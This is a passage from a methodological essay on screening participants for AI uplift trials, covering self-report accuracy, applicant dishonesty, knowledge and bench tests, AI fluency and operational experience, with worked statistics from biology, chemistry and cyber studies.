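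Some of the novices' advantage over the experts may reflect the extra time they had. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology, human pathogen and molecular biology tests.

### How accurate honest answers are

People who answer honestly can still misjudge their own ability. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared self-assessments with measured performance in areas such as academic work, medicine, languages and sport. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Correlations in the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

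A correlation of 0.29 means that self-assessments predict performance better than guessing, but too weakly to classify individuals reliably. If both measures are normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher self-assessment will be the better performer about 59% of the time. Zell and Krizan found closer agreement when people judged a specific ability and when the task was familiar and simple. This favors asking applicants about a specific skill, such as keeping human cells alive, rather than how good they are at biology.

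Programming research is more encouraging. *Measuring and Modeling Programming Experience* (Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues, 2014) compared computer science students' answers about their experience with their performance on tasks that required understanding short programs. Students' overall ratings of their own experience correlated at slightly over 0.5 with the number of tasks they solved, and predicted performance better than their years of programming did. With a correlation of that size, the person with the higher rating would perform better in about two-thirds of pairs.

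These students could compare themselves with classmates who had taken similar courses, which participants in an uplift trial often can't do. A biology student who works among professors may give themselves a lower rating than a hobbyist whose friends have never done lab work. Self-ratings are therefore more useful for ranking people within a similar group than for separating novices from experts across groups.

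People can greatly misjudge their own performance even on a single question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who said they were 100% confident in an answer scored only about 45% on average with AI access and about 35% without it. They were judging answers in an unfamiliar subject, which is harder than recalling past work, but rating one's own skill requires a similar judgement.

In the Active Site trial, participants' totals on the biology survey did not predict success in cell culture. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the survey had 1.02 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43), while those who scored one standard deviation higher in nonverbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds. Inaccurate answers may not be the reason, because most participants had little or no experience of cell culture and so differed little in it, and pipetting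 made up much of the survey total. These results suggest that adjusting the cell culture results for this survey would have added little precision.

### Why applicants might give false answers

A trial that accepts only novices gives people a reason to hide their experience. The Active Site trial offered hourly pay for up to 156 hours of work, plus a completion bonus. An applicant with three weeks of cell culture experience would have lost the pay and the bonus by answering truthfully. A trial that recruits experts creates the opposite incentive, because people can gain money or professional standing by exaggerating their experience.

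Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the people who answered the written questions had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no reward for high scores. This is a fair argument about breaking the rules during a task, but it doesn't apply to answers about eligibility, because hourly pay gives people a reason to get into a study even if they don't care how well they do. But most of these participants worked in person, so the organizers may already have known something about their backgrounds.

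Experiments confirm that some people lie to qualify for paid research. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small tasks for pay. A substantial number of people misrepresented themselves when a study stated who was eligible. Some also worked out the requirement after being turned away and changed their answers. People may be less willing to lie to uplift trial staff they will meet every day, but an eight-week trial pays much more than a short online task.

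Chandler and Paolacci also point out that when the group researchers want is rare, impostors can make up much of a sample even if most people answer honestly. Suppose 1,000 people apply to join an expert panel, 20 are real virologists, and 5% of the other 980 falsely claim to be. The recruiters would find 69 apparent virologists, of whom 49 would be impostors.

How far researchers can trust applicants' answers depends partly on where they advertise, because the same rate of lying lets more experienced people through when fewer applicants are novices. If 800 of 1,000 applicants to a novice trial are novices and 5% of the other 200 hide their experience, only 10 of the 810 people who appear eligible are experienced. If the researchers advertise mainly in biology departments and only 200 of the 1,000 applicants are novices, the same 5% rate means that 40 of the 240 who appear eligible are experienced.

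Researchers can rarely tell how many participants have lied. At the end of the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI tools during the study, against the rules, and seven gave no answer. Four is best read as a minimum, since others may have used AI tools without admitting it. The same caution applies to applicants' reports of their laboratory experience.

### Reducing the errors

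Researchers can make lying harder by not revealing which answer they want. An advertisement can invite people to a study of how people carry out technical tasks, without mentioning novices. The registration form can ask how many times applicants have performed each of twenty procedures from several fields, instead of asking whether they have less than two weeks of cell culture experience. Applicants still need to know enough about the work to give informed consent, and they may tell each other who gets accepted. Researchers should avoid telling rejected applicants which answer disqualified them and check for people who reapply with different answers.

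Records such as CVs, university transcripts and references are more useful for checking experts than novices. Recruiters can usually confirm a claimed doctorate or laboratory job, but an applicant who wants to look inexperienced can leave a job off their CV. Transcripts are harder to edit and may show practical courses, and a search for publications or professional profiles may reveal an omitted job. Even so, finding no record of experience doesn't prove that someone has none, particularly if they learned as a hobbyist.

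Researchers can also check for exaggeration by asking about techniques that don't exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes questionnaires in which people rate their familiarity with a list of items, a fifth of them invented. Someone who claims to know many of the invented items is probably exaggerating about the real ones too, so researchers can reduce that person's score or look at their application more closely. Specialists need to check that the invented names don't belong to real techniques. Northwestern blotting, for instance, sounds made up but is a real way of detecting proteins that bind to RNA.

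Asking participants whether they have used invented techniques can expose people who exaggerate their experience, but not experts who hide it, because those experts will deny having used any technique, real or invented. These questions are therefore useful for expert panels but do little to keep skilled people out of a novice trial. A scored test of knowledge or skill has a similar weakness, since an expert can deliberately give wrong answers.

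In novice trials, it may help to ask about experience again once applicants have a place and know that their answers won't affect their pay. The late survey in the Active Site trial may have had this advantage, because participants no longer needed to appear inexperienced to get in. But researchers can ask again before random assignment. Everyone in that trial completed four hours of training in using AI models before the statistician assigned them to an arm, and they could have filled in the biology survey then.

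## Testing knowledge and hands-on skill before assignment

A screening test is a scored test that researchers give before random assignment to decide who may enter a trial or which skill tier each person belongs in. It lets researchers observe a small sample of an applicant's skill instead of relying on the applicant's description of it. The uplift trials described so far admitted people based on their credentials and questionnaire answers. The best evidence on short screening tests comes from software research, where people who can't program sometimes sign up for paid studies of programmers.

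### Building a test

Researchers first choose a skill that the trial's tasks require and that experienced people have but novices lack. For a trial on growing human cells, that might be keeping bacteria out of a culture. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against outcome measures that are easy to score but don't capture the ability of interest, and baseline tests can have the same fault. A quiz on the names of cell types is easy to score, but someone could answer every question correctly and still contaminate their cultures.

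The researchers then write more questions than they need and try them on people whose experience they already know. They keep the questions that most experienced people get right and most novices get wrong. This tryout should include people near the boundary between novice and experienced, such as students with a few weeks of practice. Almost any question will separate professors from people who have never seen a laboratory, so a tryout on those two groups alone makes a test look more accurate than it will be with real applicants. The researchers should also check the finished test on new people, because some questions will have separated the first group by luck.

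Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them:

*reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores*

A test's reliability ranges from 0, when scores are pure noise, to 1, when luck has no effect on them. It depends on how closely people's scores reflect their true scores, meaning the average each person would get over many equivalent versions of the test. Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers usually estimate reliability by giving the same people two versions and correlating the results.

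Suppose scores on a 20-question test have a standard deviation of 4 points and a reliability of 0.8. The typical error in one person's score is then 4 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 1.8 points. If the pass mark is 12, someone who scores 11 could easily pass on another day.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. In this example, real differences account for 12.8 of the variance of 16, and error accounts for the other 3.2. Among novices alone, real differences might contribute only 3.2, and the reliability of the same questions would fall to 0.5. Researchers therefore can't apply a reliability figure from a mixed group of students and professors to a novice trial. If they doubled the test's length with equally good questions, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts that reliability would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

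### Setting the cut score

The cut score is the lowest score that counts as a pass. Two proportions describe how well it works:

*sensitivity = skilled people who pass ÷ all skilled people tested*

*specificity = unskilled people who fail ÷ all unskilled people tested*

Raising a test's cut score means that more programmers fail and fewer non-programmers pass. Suppose a test has six questions with five answer options each. Programmers get each question right 94% of the time, and non-programmers guess, so they are right 20% of the time.

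| Correct answers needed to pass | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 69.0% | over 99.9% |

Requiring a perfect score would turn away almost a third of the real programmers to exclude a few lucky guessers. These figures assume that each answer is independent. In practice, a weak programmer who misses one question will probably miss others, and non-programmers look up answers.

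The right cut score depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers recruiting an expert panel want few non-experts to pass, so they should set it high. Researchers running a novice trial exclude people who pass, so they should set it low, even though this will turn away some novices who guessed well.

### Short questions for programmers

Danilova and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and Evaluating Screening Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers*, set out to write questions that programmers could answer quickly and other people would usually get wrong. The team had earlier included a code-reading task in a survey of 129 people who came from a professional recruitment service and supposedly could program. Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024) report in *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* that 33 of them failed the task, while Ryan, Roedig and Stol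 (2026) report in *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!* that 96 did. The two numbers add up to 129, so one of the papers probably has passes and failures swapped, but even 33 is about a quarter of the sample.

The 2021 study tried its questions on 17 computer science students and 33 professional programmers. The researchers then gave the best questions to 52 people recruited as programmers on Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs. This group performed differently from the programmers whose skill the researchers had established, which suggests that some had overstated their experience. To test the questions against cheating, the researchers offered 47 non-programmers €2 for each correct answer and let them use any source. They noticed that many answers might have come from Google. This last test is the most useful part of the design for planning an uplift trial, because applicants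 who want a paid place have a similar reason to look up the answers.

*Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022), the team's follow-up study, reports that the most reliable questions also took the longest. It compared how 74 computer science students did with no time limit, with encouragement to work quickly, and with a strict countdown. Then 24 non-programmers attempted the questions against the countdown and failed to find the answers online in time. The team recommended six questions, with time limits ranging from 30 seconds to three minutes. They cover basic terms such as "Boolean" and "recursive function", the websites and editing software that programmers use, and reading short pieces of code.

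A time limit involves the same trade-off as a cut score. A shorter limit stops more people from looking up answers, but it also fails skilled people who read slowly or work in a second language.

According to Ryan and colleagues, about 6% of genuine programmers in the 2021 study failed one of the code-reading questions, which gives that question a sensitivity of about 94%. They used it in their own unpaid survey of 1,048 people who coded regularly, along with a second code question and two attention checks. They excluded the 86 people who got any of the four wrong, 51 of whom had failed the code question with the 6% failure rate.

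When the researchers later read everything these 86 people had written, they estimated that up to 86% were real developers. The code in the questions resembled the language C, which some specialists in Python or databases never use at work. The survey offered no payment, so it probably attracted few impostors, and most of the people who failed the screen were real programmers who had made mistakes.

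Ryan and colleagues report that researchers recruited 260 people from a paid platform who said they could program with Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser. The researchers gave them all six recommended questions and a seventh about Node.js, and only 55 people passed all seven. If all 260 had been programmers with a 6% chance of failing each question, about 170 would have passed. The Node.js question may have been harder than the rest, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of these people couldn't do what they claimed.

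### How AI tools defeat online tests

The team developed these questions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Serafini and colleagues gave ChatGPT each of the six questions ten times, without the answer options, and it answered correctly every time. They also estimated how long a participant would need to cheat with ChatGPT. For the question about recursive functions, they allowed 17 seconds to type it, about four for the reply and five to pick the matching option, a total of about 26 seconds against a limit of 30. The estimates for the other five questions were also within their limits.

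Serafini and colleagues then designed questions around pictures, which people could not paste into ChatGPT as text. Participants saw a diagram of a programming concept for 7 to 15 seconds, then the question and one- or two-word answer choices for another 12 to 15 seconds. The researchers tested 28 questions, some of which asked people to interpret code, on 121 programmers and non-programmers. They told half of the participants to use ChatGPT. The set of questions they recommend takes less than three minutes, and they report that it keeps 94.83% of programmers and excludes 99.47% of non-programmers.

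The 99.47% specificity is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. With at most 121 non-programmers, a single person passing would lower specificity from 100% to about 99.2%. The 99.47% must therefore have been calculated, probably by combining the pass rates on separate questions, rather than by counting how many people passed the whole set.

*Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* (Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now get around the picture questions. The researchers tested video and audio questions that reveal the key information step by step on 74 people, who were programmers, non-programmers without AI tools, or non-programmers using ChatGPT. On the audio questions, programmers answered accurately with little time pressure, while non-programmers using ChatGPT struggled to find the answers in time. But a cheat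 with an AI tool that follows speech in real time might not need to type anything, so the audio questions may also stop working.

Ryan and colleagues gave the six older questions to five AI models. All five models got five of the questions right, and three also got the sixth. After reviewing other defenses, they concluded that every current method of screening online surveys is open to fraud. They advise researchers either to pay only developers they already know or to offer no payment.

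An uplift trial that takes weeks can hardly avoid paying its participants, but its organizers often meet them in person and can watch them take the test. They can also justify a harder test than survey researchers can. Ryan and colleagues describe a paid interview study that asked applicants to write short programs and warned that it would check for AI-written answers. The researchers judged 99.5% of responses valid, compared with less than half in two of their surveys. That comparison relies on their own judgment of validity, although the twelve applicants they then interviewed did appear experienced.

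AI tools matter less in a novice trial, where the worry is that skilled applicants will fail on purpose. Researchers can catch clumsy attempts with multiple-choice questions, because someone has to know the correct answers to avoid them all. On 30 questions with five options each, a person who guesses gets about six right on average and has about a 1 in 800 chance of getting none right. This method would not catch an expert who deliberately answers about six correctly.

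### Pipetting as a bench test

Written tests and completed courses reveal little about tacit knowledge, so researchers running trials with laboratory work need a performance test, in which applicants carry out a procedure and staff measure the result.

The pipetting task in the Active Site trial is a good model for one. Participants used adjustable pipettes to dilute a yellow dye to 15 different strengths. A machine then measured how much light each sample absorbed, which depends on how much dye it contains. Hong and colleagues calculated two numbers for each dilution:

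*percent error = |measured value − correct value| ÷ correct value × 100*

*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of repeated samples ÷ their mean × 100*

To pass, a participant had to keep both the error and the coefficient of variation at or below 5% for every dilution. The two measures detect different faults. If the correct value is 100, someone whose three samples all come out at 110 is consistent but has an error of 10%, perhaps because they set the pipette wrongly. Someone who gets 90, 100 and 110 is right on average, but their coefficient of variation is 10%, which points to unsteady technique.

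Participants did the pipetting task after random assignment, using the resources of their own arm, so their results are an outcome of the trial and not a measure of baseline expertise. The median number of attempts needed to pass was five in the AI arm and eight in the control arm. The final pass rates were closer, at about 82% and 78%. If researchers treated pipetting scores as a baseline and compared only people with equal scores, their estimate of the AI models' effect would leave out any benefit that came from better pipetting.

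To use the task as a screening test, researchers would have to give it before assignment, without internet or AI access and with written instructions. Active Site's participants had to work out a method themselves, so their results reflected research as well as hands-on skills.

The pass mark would need to change too. So few participants passed at first that Hong and colleagues added an easier 10% standard on the second day to let them move on to other tasks. If nearly every applicant fails, a pass-or-fail result can't distinguish a complete beginner from someone with some practice (a floor effect). Researchers could avoid this by recording each person's actual error and variation.

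Because participants must get all 15 dilutions right, a single attempt is also an unreliable measure of their skill. A competent worker with a 98% chance of success on each dilution would get all 15 right only about 74% of the time. An average over the 15 dilutions would be less sensitive to one slip. Researchers would need results from experienced laboratory workers and from beginners before choosing a cut score, and the test would still measure only pipetting.

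### Matching experts to their specialty

Researchers also need to verify expertise when they compare an AI model's score with human experts' scores. METR's comparison between OpenAI's o3 and virologists answering questions in their own specialties comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions.

Matching questions to each expert's specialty can change whether an AI model appears to outperform experts. Suppose a virologist can answer 40% of the questions in their own specialty and 15% of the rest. If one in five randomly selected questions falls within that specialty, the virologist would score 20%. A model that scores 30% on both kinds of question would beat that score, but it would fall short of the virologist's 40% on matched questions. A benchmark builder who checked only for a doctorate in virology could therefore report that a model outperforms experts when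 it has outperformed people answering questions mostly outside their specialty.

To match questions to each person's expertise, researchers have to establish which viruses and techniques that person has worked with, preferably from publications or references. They also have to score the model separately on each expert's questions, since some sets will be harder than others.

An expert tier in an uplift trial needs the same care, because a plant virologist may be a novice at the trial's tasks. Some of the Python programmers in the survey by Ryan and colleagues similarly struggled with code that looked like C.

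### Costs of testing and ways to reduce them

A test can teach people the skill it measures. Most participants in the Active Site trial passed the pipetting task after failing several times, so they evidently improved with practice. If everyone takes the same test before assignment, the comparison between the arms stays fair, but the participants are no longer quite the novices the researchers meant to study. A test may also show people in the AI arm what to ask the model about. Researchers can limit both effects by allowing one attempt, giving no feedback, and testing a related skill instead of the task itself. For example, an applicant to a trial on human cell culture could be asked to transfer harmless yeast between flasks without contaminating it.

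Applicants may also learn the questions in advance by talking to each other or looking up ones that researchers have published. Ryan and colleagues tried to disguise the two code questions they borrowed by changing "hello world" in the code to "lorem ipsum", which might hinder a search engine but not an AI model that can read the code. It is safer to prepare several versions of a test and have applicants take it under supervision on locked-down computers. The laptops that Active Site gave participants were suitable for this.

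In misuse research, screening questions can be dangerous. Asking applicants to find the missing step in a method for making a pathogen would draw attention to a step that matters, and if most applicants never take part, the question would reach many more people than the trial does. Harmless substitutes avoid most of this risk. Hong and colleagues used a food dye, a laboratory strain of bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease throughout their trial, and a screening test could use the same materials.

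Tests take time, and some applicants will give up. Serafini and colleagues note that people have refused long screening procedures, which is one reason they kept theirs under three minutes. Paying applicants for their time should reduce dropout and the risk that only the more confident people stay. Because a bench test requires staff and laboratory space, researchers can also narrow the field with a short written test first and give the bench test only to people who are otherwise eligible. They should report how many people left at each stage and what experience those people had reported, so that readers can judge how much the test changed the group.

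## AI fluency, operational experience and general ability

A screening test can show that an applicant is new to laboratory work, but applicants differ in other skills that affect how much they can do with an AI model. A software engineer who has never studied biology may be very good at getting useful answers from a model. A retired customs investigator may know how smugglers avoid inspections without knowing any chemistry. On a single scale from novice to expert, both would rank at the bottom, alongside people with neither skill.

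Researchers can keep these differences visible by recording a profile of each participant, with a separate score for each of five traits.

| Trait | What it covers | How researchers could measure it before assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The facts and principles of the relevant science | A written test |
| Hands-on experience | Practice in the procedures the trial uses | Counts of completed procedures, or a bench test |
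| Operational experience | Practice in the non-scientific parts of an attack, such as acquiring materials and avoiding detection | Questions about past work, or a harmless planning exercise |
| AI fluency | Getting useful work out of an AI model and spotting its errors | A task done with a model on an unrelated subject |
| General reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | A standard reasoning test |

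McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on uplift trials in chemistry and biology. Several said that recording participants' education, scientific background, AI experience, and cognitive or behavioral traits can help. Their list doesn't include operational experience, which matters most in trials where people plan an attack from start to finish.

Adding the five scores together would hide what the profile is meant to show. Suppose researchers score each trait from 0 to 4 and meet these three people:

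| | Domain knowledge | Hands-on experience | Operational experience | AI fluency | General reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Retired customs investigator | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Biology doctoral student | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Their totals are equal, but they need different kinds of help. The engineer and the investigator both lack scientific knowledge, though the engineer is better able to get it from a model. The student mainly lacks operational skill.

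Researchers can recruit deliberately on one or two traits and use the others to describe who took part, which is more practical than creating a separate tier for every combination of traits. Splitting each of five traits into high and low gives 32 combinations, so a trial as large as Active Site's would have, on average, fewer than five people in each, split between two arms.

### Measuring AI fluency

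Spotting a model's errors depends partly on domain knowledge. Anyone can learn that models sometimes invent facts, but checking whether a model has picked the right DNA fragment requires some knowledge of molecular biology. An AI fluency test about biology would therefore favor biologists, so researchers who want to measure AI fluency separately from biology knowledge should set the test in another subject.

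Trials have mostly used questionnaires to measure AI fluency. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants about their experience with AI models and tried to spread each level of experience evenly across their groups. Hong and colleagues also asked about prior experience, and gave participants 12 questions about how useful and easy to use they found AI models. On those questions, the AI arm averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the control arm 3.9. The 12 questions measure attitudes, and people who like AI models don't necessarily use them well.

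A hacking competition provides more direct evidence that AI fluency and domain knowledge are separate. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 players in a 24-hour capture-the-flag event at a university. In such events, teams look for weaknesses in practice software and files, and prove success by finding hidden text. The researchers scored each player's security expertise from a survey, and separately scored AI expertise by how many security challenges the player had previously solved with AI help: none, up to five, up to ten, or more.

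Players with little security expertise but high AI expertise achieved competitive scores, while AI novices with intermediate security expertise solved few challenges. A scale based only on security knowledge would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

However, the study shows only an association. It had no control arm, because every player had access to an AI assistant, and dividing 41 people by two traits leaves small groups. The measure of AI expertise also includes some security experience, since someone who has solved a dozen security challenges with AI has practiced security. An office worker who uses AI models all day would score zero if they had never tried hacking.

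Tang and colleagues also analyzed 2,299 chat messages. More expert players gave the assistant richer technical detail, while some less expert players kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. But a few players with little or no security knowledge used the assistant to learn the concepts they lacked, and then solved challenges they could not otherwise have solved. Researchers could test for these habits when measuring fluency, particularly by observing how people respond when a model's first answer is wrong.

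Such a test might ask applicants to solve several problems in an unrelated subject with a model's help, including one that the model is known to get wrong. Researchers would give all applicants the test before assigning them to groups, with the same model and time limit. They should also test the model alone. If it solves 60% of the problems and an applicant using it solves 40%, the applicant is getting less from the model than it can provide. Zhang and colleagues included models working alone as a comparison group in their biology trial, so the scores of novices who used the models can be compared with the models' own scores in the same way.

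### What Active Site's four-hour course achieved

Researchers can try to even out participants' AI fluency through training instead of selecting people by it. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour introduction to AI models before random assignment, so that they would start with similar familiarity. Participants practiced writing prompts, working with images and documents, and guarding against made-up answers. The exercises used general scenarios, some close to biology, but no examples from the trial's tasks.

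Training both arms also avoids a problem that McCaslin and colleagues describe. If only the AI arm attends a course, any chemistry or biology the course teaches could improve that arm's results and make the model look more helpful than it is.

Participants still used the models in different ways after the course. Those in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture is an obvious thing to ask a model about. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's.

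Heavy use is also an unreliable sign of fluency, because someone who is struggling may send more prompts than a skilled user. In the AI arm, participants who used one standard deviation more tokens per session had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For image uploads, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). The first interval runs from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence about whether using the models more helped.

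Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models effectively may take more skill than participants already had or gained in four hours, and that future trials could train people more thoroughly and more often. This is a plausible explanation for the small uplift, but not the only one. They also found that the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task, which better prompting might not have fixed. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

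Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that participants in the AI arm often use the models less than researchers expect, but some had seen participants rely on the models so heavily that they neglected the internet. A good training course would therefore teach participants when to use other sources as well as how to write a prompt.

### Training participants or taking them as they are

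Whether to train participants to use AI depends on what the trial is meant to measure. A company that wants to know what ordinary users could do with a model today should accept participants with whatever AI skills they already have. The case for training is stronger if the company wants to know how much a determined attacker could achieve, because someone who spends months planning an attack has time to learn how to use a model. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants should be trained or already familiar with AI tools if a trial aims to measure the most a model can contribute.

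Researchers who recruit people already fluent with AI, instead of training participants, may also select for other traits. Heavy users of AI models may be more technical, better educated or more confident with unfamiliar software. If they gain more than a typical novice, researchers can't tell whether fluency or one of these other traits made the difference. Training changes fluency without changing the other traits, although a short course may not change it much.

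Results from untrained people may also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues expect novices to get better at using AI models as the tools become more familiar and easier to use. Newer tools may also require less fluency. Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents, AI systems that choose their own next steps and tools, on the same 17 challenges as the players. The best agent earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have placed it second in the competition. Its model fees were $96.32. The researchers concluded that poor prompting and missing context had often held the human teams back, whereas the agents could direct themselves. A person who writes poor prompts might therefore gain much more from an agent than from a chatbot.

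For decisions about safeguards, training both arms is the better default, provided that researchers measure fluency before and after the course. The first score shows how fluent participants already were, and the change in score shows whether the course worked. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report both the training and participants' existing AI experience. A larger trial could randomly assign some people with AI access to skip the course, to show how much of the uplift depends on training. In a trial of 153 people, however, three equal arms would have only 51 people each.

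### Operational experience

Making a dangerous substance and buying the equipment without attracting attention take different skills, and a person may have one without the other. Gupta and colleagues' eligibility rules limit scientific education but not operational experience. Their grading separates the two more carefully, because technical experts graded the science in each plan and operational experts graded the practical steps.

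Both panels also estimated the chance that each plan as a whole would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear part, the stolen material. For plans written or revised with the AI model, their average estimates were:

| Part of the trial | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 14% |

The operational experts were more optimistic about every part of the plans, especially the biological part. The plans may have been stronger operationally than scientifically, or the operational experts may have missed scientific obstacles. The ratings can't separate these explanations, because each panel had its own expertise. A single overall grade would depend heavily on which kind of expert gave it.

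In the chemical part, Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift, but operational scores improved by close to the researchers' threshold when participants used the model to revise an existing plan. A participant with a police or military background might have gained less from this help than a student who had taken the same chemistry courses. Researchers could record such differences by asking about specific activities, such as buying controlled goods, arranging international transport or investigating smuggling. Job titles are less informative, since a soldier may have worked in logistics, intelligence or catering.

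In cyber research, operational and hands-on experience overlap because breaking into a computer network is both a technical procedure and an operation that someone may detect. A score for offensive security practice may cover most of both, but it won't measure whether a person can hide their identity or move stolen money.

### When skill belongs to a team

An attack might involve several people with different skills, so RAND's 2024 study tested red teams, which are groups that play the part of an attacker. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The study used models available in the summer of 2023 and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If AI access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about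 64% of the time.

A high p-value from 15 cells is weak evidence that the models were unhelpful. Each cell produced one plan, so adding members to a cell would not have added results to compare. Even if the cells had been split as evenly as possible between the two conditions, the study would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations in plan quality.

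Gupta and colleagues mention several types of cell but don't describe the members' backgrounds. Those backgrounds matter because an average can hide what a team can do. A cell with a virologist, a former intelligence officer and an AI engineer might have the same average score for biological knowledge as a cell of three biology students, but only the first has an experienced person for each part of the work. The highest score on each trait is often a better measure of a team than the average, provided that its members share what they know.

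A team trial can test whether an AI model makes up for a missing specialist. Researchers would need to form some cells with a biologist and some without, then randomly assign AI access within each type. If cells without a biologist caught up with those that had one when given the model, that would suggest the model had partly made up for the missing biologist. Fifteen cells are too few for this, since dividing them among the four combinations leaves three or four in each.

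A team trial can't show how much the model helped any one member. If the most fluent member does all the prompting, the other members' AI skills hardly affect the result. Researchers should record who used the model and not apply a result from teams of mixed skill to a person working alone.

### Novices and experts in cyber trials

Meta ran an early cyber trial to assess Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe how 62 volunteers from Meta attempted hacking challenges for an hour with the internet but no AI model, then for an hour with both the internet and Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, explains that the researchers divided the volunteers into 31 experts and 31 novices based on their experience in offensive security.

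Neither group showed a statistically significant improvement in the share of the challenges it completed. Wan and colleagues also report "marginal benefits for novices", which fits that result if the benefits were too small to distinguish from chance. They caution that success rates varied widely between people and that other factors may have affected the comparison, so the trial could detect only large effects.

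Meta's novices were also novices in a narrow sense, since they had technical backgrounds and some may have known a great deal about programming or networks without having attacked a system. McCaslin and colleagues warn that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers a trial is meant to represent. On a five-part profile, these volunteers might score low for hands-on experience but fairly high for domain knowledge and AI fluency.

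The order of the sessions makes the comparison between the two groups harder to interpret. Everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice. Novices probably had more to learn from that hour than experts, so practice alone could have produced a small gain for them. Fatigue could have reduced either group's scores. Giving half of each group the model in the first session would have spread these effects across both conditions, although people who started with the model might have carried what they learned into the second session.

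Later cyber research defines its tiers differently. RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute concerned "lower-skilled threat actors". The competition studied by Tang and colleagues was not an uplift trial, but its researchers divided players more finely than Meta did:

| Study | Basis for the tiers | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Offensive security experience | 31 novices and 31 experts |
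| Tang and colleagues | Self-reported security expertise | 12 with zero expertise, 10 novices, 16 intermediates and 3 experts |

A "novice" in the competition had some security expertise, because people with none had a lower tier. Meta used the word for everyone who was not an expert.

The competition also shows why experience and knowledge need separate scores. Eight of the ten highest-scoring players had attended no more than two previous competitions, and four of those eight had attended none. All but one of the eight reported at least intermediate security expertise. Counting only past competitions would therefore have classed some of the most capable players as beginners. Most players had little competition experience (36 of the 41 had attended four competitions or fewer), so these results don't show that it is useless.

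### Are novices interchangeable?

Some people argue that novices are easier to study than experts because novices are roughly interchangeable. They reason that limiting participants' prior laboratory time produces a group in which nobody can do the work yet. A group of experts might include both a newly qualified virologist and someone who has run a laboratory for twenty years, so an expert baseline is hard to define.

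The Active Site trial tests the first half of this argument. Hong and colleagues gave participants a short version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal reasoning test in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. In the control arm, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 1.95 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). With that odds ratio, if someone with an average score had a 60% chance of success, someone who scored one standard deviation higher would have about a 75% chance, and someone who scored one standard deviation lower would have about a 43% chance.

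The estimate in the AI arm was similar, at 1.84, although its interval of 0.94 to 3.62 narrowly includes 1, which would mean no relationship. The difference between 1.95 and 1.84 is far too small to suggest that reasoning mattered more without AI access.

All these people had met the same two-week limit on laboratory experience, which made them similar in that one trait, but they were clearly not interchangeable. Most scored near the bottom of the survey of biology experience, so they could have similar scores while differing greatly in reasoning, use of AI models and other traits that affect performance.

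Only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the trial, so it was not a true baseline measure. Eight weeks of laboratory work probably didn't change their reasoning ability much, but those who had failed repeatedly may have been tired or discouraged and tried less hard on the test, which would make reasoning look more important than it was. The finding is limited to cell culture because too few people completed the later tasks for a similar analysis.

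The second half of the argument is stronger. Experts vary in specialty and years of practice, and a trial can rarely recruit many of them. This variation mainly makes the estimate less precise, which is a serious problem in a small trial. It doesn't make a randomized comparison unfair, any more than variation among novices does.

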